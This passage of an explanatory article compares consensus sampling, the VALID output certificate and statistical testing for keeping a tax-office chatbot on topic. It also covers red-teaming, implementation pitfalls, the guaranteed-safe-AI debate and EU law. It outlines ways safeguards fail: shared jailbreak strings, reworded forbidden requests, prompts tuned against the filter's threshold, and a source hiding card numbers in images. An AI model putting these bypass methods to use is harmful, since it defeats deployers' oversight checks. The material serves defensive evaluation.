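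A system can instead search a collection of reviewed documents and show the best matching passage word for word. The guarantee is the same as for approved answers, but the collection can be much larger because the organisation may already have the documents. The system still can't combine two passages or adapt one to the user's situation. The deployer also has to control who can add to the collection, since an outsider could add forbidden text if, for example, it includes customer reviews.

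In many chatbots, the model instead reads the retrieved passages and writes its own answer, under instructions to rely only on what they contain. This produces more helpful answers, but the guarantee no longer applies because the model can again write any text.

### Requiring several models to agree

If a deployer wants free text and a bound on the whole forbidden set, one option is to require agreement among several models. The consensus sampling method of Kalai and colleagues does this without a definition of F. Suppose there are three models, and the deployer assumes that at least two are safe. The software then proceeds as follows:

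1. Pick one of the three models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives this response.
3. Release the response with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest values divided by the average of all three.
4. If the software doesn't release it, repeat from step 1. After R rounds, abstain.

If all three models give the response the same probability, the software always releases it. If one model gives it 10⁻¹² and the others 10⁻²⁰, the software releases it about once in 33 million draws. A response that only one model is likely to write is therefore rarely released.

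The limit mentioned earlier then holds for every prompt and every forbidden set:

P(the response lies in F) ≤ R × the average risk of the two safest models

A model's risk is its total probability of giving any forbidden response to that prompt. Unlike VALID's factor of 2^(kN), R is the same for responses of every length, so the bound applies to the combined probability of all wordings.

The bound is low only if the safe models rarely give forbidden answers. If the two safest models give them 1% and 3% of the time on a prompt, four rounds give a bound of 8%. If a jailbreak works on all three models, the bound is useless. The method can protect a deployer from one bad model even if nobody knows which one it is, but the deployer needs other evidence that the remaining models withstand the prompt.

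Safe models have to agree often enough to produce an answer. Their overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability that any of them gives each response. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. To guarantee abstaining less than 1% of the time, the deployer would need 44 rounds, which makes the risk bound 44 times the average risk of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may be exponentially small for long texts, because two models rarely give similar probabilities to the same long response.

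Their image experiment didn't test this problem. On 30 prompts, they combined two ordinary sources with one that hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never released a picture with a hidden number, and with four rounds it never abstained. But both ordinary sources used the same image model, so they agreed completely. With so few prompts, the true rate of either kind of failure could be as high as 12%.

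In principle, the theorem could also protect against jailbreaks that work on every model. The deployer could combine the main model with a guide that never sees the prompt, and assume that only one of the two is safe. The bound would then be R × G(F) for every prompt, where G(F) is the guide's total probability of writing forbidden text. Kalai and colleagues don't propose this, and such a system would almost always abstain. Even with the perfect guide from the earlier million-question example, the overlap would be only about one in a million.

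*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, the software chooses one of the rejected responses. The paper's risk bound then has two parts:

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × risk of the fallback

Z is the probability that a single round releases a response. The paper treats the second part as negligible, which is correct if Z isn't too small and R is large. But if Z is 0.001 and R is 10, the software uses the fallback 99% of the time, and the proof places no useful limit on the fallback's risk. For long texts, the system would therefore replace most abstentions with answers that have no guarantee.

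Kalai and colleagues point out that models agree much more easily when there are few possible outputs. Suppose the models only decide whether a request is on-topic. If one safe model answers "no" with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, their overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the system rarely has to abstain. The theorem then limits the chance of wrongly allowing an off-topic request to R times the average chance for the safest models. The deployer would still have to test how often those models wrongly allow a disguised request.

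## How do the two kinds of evidence compare for one chatbot?

Suppose a tax office runs a chatbot that answers 10 requests a second, or about 315 million a year. Its staff have two pieces of evidence that the chatbot stays on topic. First, they checked its responses to 3,000 requests drawn at random from recent traffic and found none that were forbidden. Second, they run the chatbot behind VALID with a domain certificate of ε = 10⁻⁹, the level that Emde and colleagues recommend for this much traffic.

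### What each number allows in a year

By the 3/n rule, the clean test allows a failure rate of up to 0.1% at 95% confidence, or about 315,000 forbidden responses a year. Under the certificate, any one forbidden response appears at most 315 million × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.3, times a year on average, and the chance that it appears at all is at most 27%. Both of the certificate's limits hold even if every request comes from an attacker who has found the best possible prompt.

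Emde and colleagues conclude that an ε of about 10⁻⁹ is enough for a deployer who can tolerate one response a year from a set of forbidden responses. That ε is too large for a set with more than three members, because it allows each response about 0.3 times a year. For a list of 10,000 responses, the total allowed is about 3,150 a year. To limit the whole list to one a year, the tax office would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ and would have to accept more false refusals.

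The office may get a lower limit by adding up the atomic limits of the listed responses instead of multiplying the highest one by 10,000. This is easy for a finite list, though nobody can do it for the whole forbidden set F. If one response had a limit of 10⁻⁹ and the other 9,999 had limits of 10⁻¹², the sum would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 3.5 responses a year.

| Evidence | Prompts covered | Responses covered | Most allowed in a year |
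|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean test prompts | Traffic like the sample | Every forbidden response | 315,000 (95% confidence) |
| Certificate of 10⁻⁹ | All | One given response | 0.3 |
| Certificate of 10⁻⁹ | All | A list of 10,000 | 3,150 |
| Certificate of 10⁻⁹ | All | Every forbidden response | No useful limit |

The certificate isn't necessarily a million times stronger than the test, even though 0.3 is about a millionth of 315,000. The test limits the total failure rate on ordinary requests, while the certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, on all requests. If forbidden advice has a million wordings, the certificate's limits add up to 0.1%, the same as the test's limit.

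Each kind of evidence can also miss a failure that the other would reveal. A chatbot might never stray on ordinary requests but recite one forbidden text whenever a user adds a certain junk string. It would pass the test, but it couldn't have a useful certificate for that text. A second chatbot might give forbidden advice in 1% of its replies, spread evenly over 10 million wordings. Each wording would have a probability of 10⁻⁹, so the chatbot could have the certificate, but 3,000 test prompts would produce about 30 failures.

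Sampling real traffic doesn't solve the problem of attackers, even if the traffic already includes some. Suppose attackers send 100 requests a day with a string that works every time. They get 36,500 forbidden responses a year, but their requests are only about 0.01% of the traffic, so a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 71% chance of including none of them. If the attackers share the string, the number of failures could rise tenfold within a week.

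If the office ran a larger test of 300,000 prompts, about eight hours of traffic, and found no failures, the limit would fall to 3,150 forbidden responses a year. This equals the certificate's limit for the list of 10,000, but the test's limit would cover every wording. It would still apply only to traffic like the sample, and only if the judge recognised every failure.

### Certifying the output and red-teaming the rest

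The two kinds of evidence work better together if the tax office uses the certificate for the final output step and has its red-teamers test the proof's assumptions. VALID suits this arrangement because its bound, 2^(kN) × T × G(y), doesn't contain the main model's probability. The office can therefore replace the main model without changing any atomic limit, as long as the software uses the new model's actual probabilities. It would have to repeat its tests after the change, including the one for false refusals. If it retrained the guide for a new tax year, it would also have to recalculate the limits, which for a list of 10,000 responses means running the small guide model 10,000 times.

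An input filter in front of VALID can't loosen the bound either, because the bound holds for whatever prompts get through. But the benefit of stacking two ordinary filters depends on whether they make the same mistakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains that if two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates. Suppose 1% of the tax chatbot's requests are off-topic, which is about 3.15 million a year, and each of two filters misses 1% of those. If the misses are independent, about 315 off-topic requests a year get past both filters. If both filters miss the same requests, 31,500 get past, and an attacker will look for requests that both miss.

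Before attacking the model, red-teamers can test the definition of its domain. They could write borderline answers and ask several tax officers to sort them into allowed and forbidden. Explaining a legal way to reduce a tax bill is probably allowed and explaining how to hide income is not, but the officers may disagree about an aggressive scheme that no court has ruled on. If they can't agree on a response, the limit for that response can't show whether the chatbot is safe.

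This matters more for a tax chatbot than for the medical one in the experiments. Advice on tax fraud uses the same vocabulary as legitimate tax advice, so a guide trained on tax documents may give it a fairly high probability. The certificate is then likely to be tight for love poems and Python code but loose for fraud advice, which would embarrass a tax office most. For fraud, the office would have to rely mainly on a guard classifier and tests of that classifier.

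A second group of red-teamers can attack the filter itself, looking for prompts that bring a forbidden response as close as possible to the filter's limit. Emde and colleagues expect that outsiders usually won't have a copy of the guide. The office's own red-teamers have both models and can calculate the ratio for every attempt, so they should find weaknesses sooner.

One promising attack would be to ask for forbidden advice in varied or surprising wording. The certificate doesn't limit the total across wordings, so only testing can show how often this works. Red-teamers would change their prompts after each reply, unlike Zhang and colleagues, who used a fixed set of disguised mathematics problems. Red-teamers should also ask questions about other subjects that have short, tax-like answers, because the guide scores an answer without its question.

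The surrounding software needs tests too, because a small programming error can invalidate the bound. The theorem uses powers of 2, but Emde and colleagues write the test in their algorithm as "log" without a base, and in many programming languages the standard log function gives the natural logarithm. With the medical threshold of 5.35, a programmer who used that function would let the main model's probability exceed the guide's by a factor of about 211 per token instead of 41. If the guide gave a 30-token response an average probability of 1% per token, the bound would then be above 1 and guarantee nothing, while the office's paperwork still listed it as 2 × 10⁻¹². One of the paper's lemmas also gives the acceptance condition as L(y | x) ≤ kG(y), although its proof uses the correct limit, 2^(kN) × G(y). Software that followed the printed lemma would reject most long answers.

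Other errors can arise where VALID meets the rest of the product:

- If a later filter rejects an answer and the software asks VALID for another, each new call adds up to T more draws, which the bound has to include.
- If the software shortens or translates an answer after VALID has released it, the user receives a different text from the one VALID checked.
- If the guide crashes or responds too slowly, the software might release the main model's answer unchecked.

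Testers can look for all of these by inserting known forbidden texts at each point and confirming that none reaches the user.

Similar problems have come up in cryptography, where formal proofs have a longer history. In February 2026, the company Cryspen wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of its cryptography library. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, one in a proof that the documentation describes as complete and two in the mathematical specification of an encryption method. A proof takes the specification, which describes what the code should do, as given. This is one side's account of a dispute, and it may not be accurate.

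### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into proofs for AI systems in general. Emde and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as an advocate of upper bounds on harmful behaviour. Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which argues that developers of AI systems above some level of risk should have to show quantitative evidence that the systems are safe.

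Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't supply this evidence. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got around its restrictions within a day of its release. Even a long record without failures is a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only until other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

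"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves or calculates how likely the system is to meet the specification. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and calls for at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. Automated red-teaming without access to the model's internals is level 4. Level 9 requires a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to check. VALID's proof for a single named response would qualify for level 10, since it takes less than a page.

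The specification is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a precise specification would need a very detailed world model. For the tax chatbot, the same sentence about a deduction could be correct for one user and costly for another who lives elsewhere or files a year later. The developer could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a model's beliefs. A simpler measure can stand in for harm, but it may stop tracking harm once someone optimises against it. VALID's guide score is such a measure, and an attacker has a reason to optimise against it.

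Critics think these difficulties make proofs less valuable than their supporters suggest. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather that effort went directly into working out what could go wrong. He also argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. VALID avoids the objection about size because its proof doesn't require examining the parameters, but the tax office still has to show that its list of forbidden responses represents what attackers want.

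Galois sells formal verification, and its article *Specifications Don't Exist* describes the company's several years of work on a formal specification of PDF, a file format with a published standard and many independent readers. The result matched neither what existing readers do nor what people agree they should do. Most files in a large collection couldn't be classified as clearly good or bad, because every reader repairs faulty files in its own way. The article argues that a good specification makes verification possible, though still a lot of work, and that most software has none. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will soon verify the few kinds of program that are easy to specify and then get stuck for lack of specifications.

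"On-topic for a tax chatbot" is at least as vague as "a valid PDF". But Galois also points out that a test case is a small, partial specification that is useful immediately. The list of 10,000 forbidden responses works the same way. It doesn't define F, but each entry is an exact text the office doesn't want, and VALID can limit the probability of each one.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about starting conditions. These are serious problems for proving that a robot or a laboratory machine is safe, but they matter less for VALID, whose theorem is only about the probability of a text.

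Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. The guarantee can also include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved within it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues add that better AI could help people write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate versions differ.

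The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes tests that take little effort and several layers of defence, and Hatfield-Dodds also supports a portfolio, with formal verification as one part. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a proof in such a portfolio rules out attacks that exploit a mismatch between the specification and the program, but not those that exploit a mismatch between the specification and the world. For topic restriction, the critics are right about where the difficulty lies. Emde and colleagues' proof is short and sound, and most of the remaining risk comes from the choice of forbidden responses and the guide's scores.

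### What EU law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare accuracy levels and the relevant measures in the system's instructions for use. The article sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require a mathematical proof.

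The requirement on attacks is also flexible. High-risk systems must be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their behavior. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal requires technical measures against inputs designed to make a model err, but only "where appropriate". The tax office could use a certificate to support a claim of resilience, and its test results to support the accuracy figures it declares. Neither would automatically satisfy the law, because the required level depends on the circumstances and the risks.

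Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal and technical shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the law's terms with those of machine-learning research. The law leaves some of this work to future benchmarks and measurement methods, whose development the Commission must encourage. Until those exist, a provider has to justify its own choice of measure. That choice greatly affects the reported result, since the tax chatbot's provider could report either a limit of 0.3 or 315,000 failures a year for the same system.

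The article applies only to high-risk systems, so the tax office would first have to determine whether its chatbot is one. That could depend on whether the chatbot only explains the rules or also helps decide individual cases. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product-safety law.
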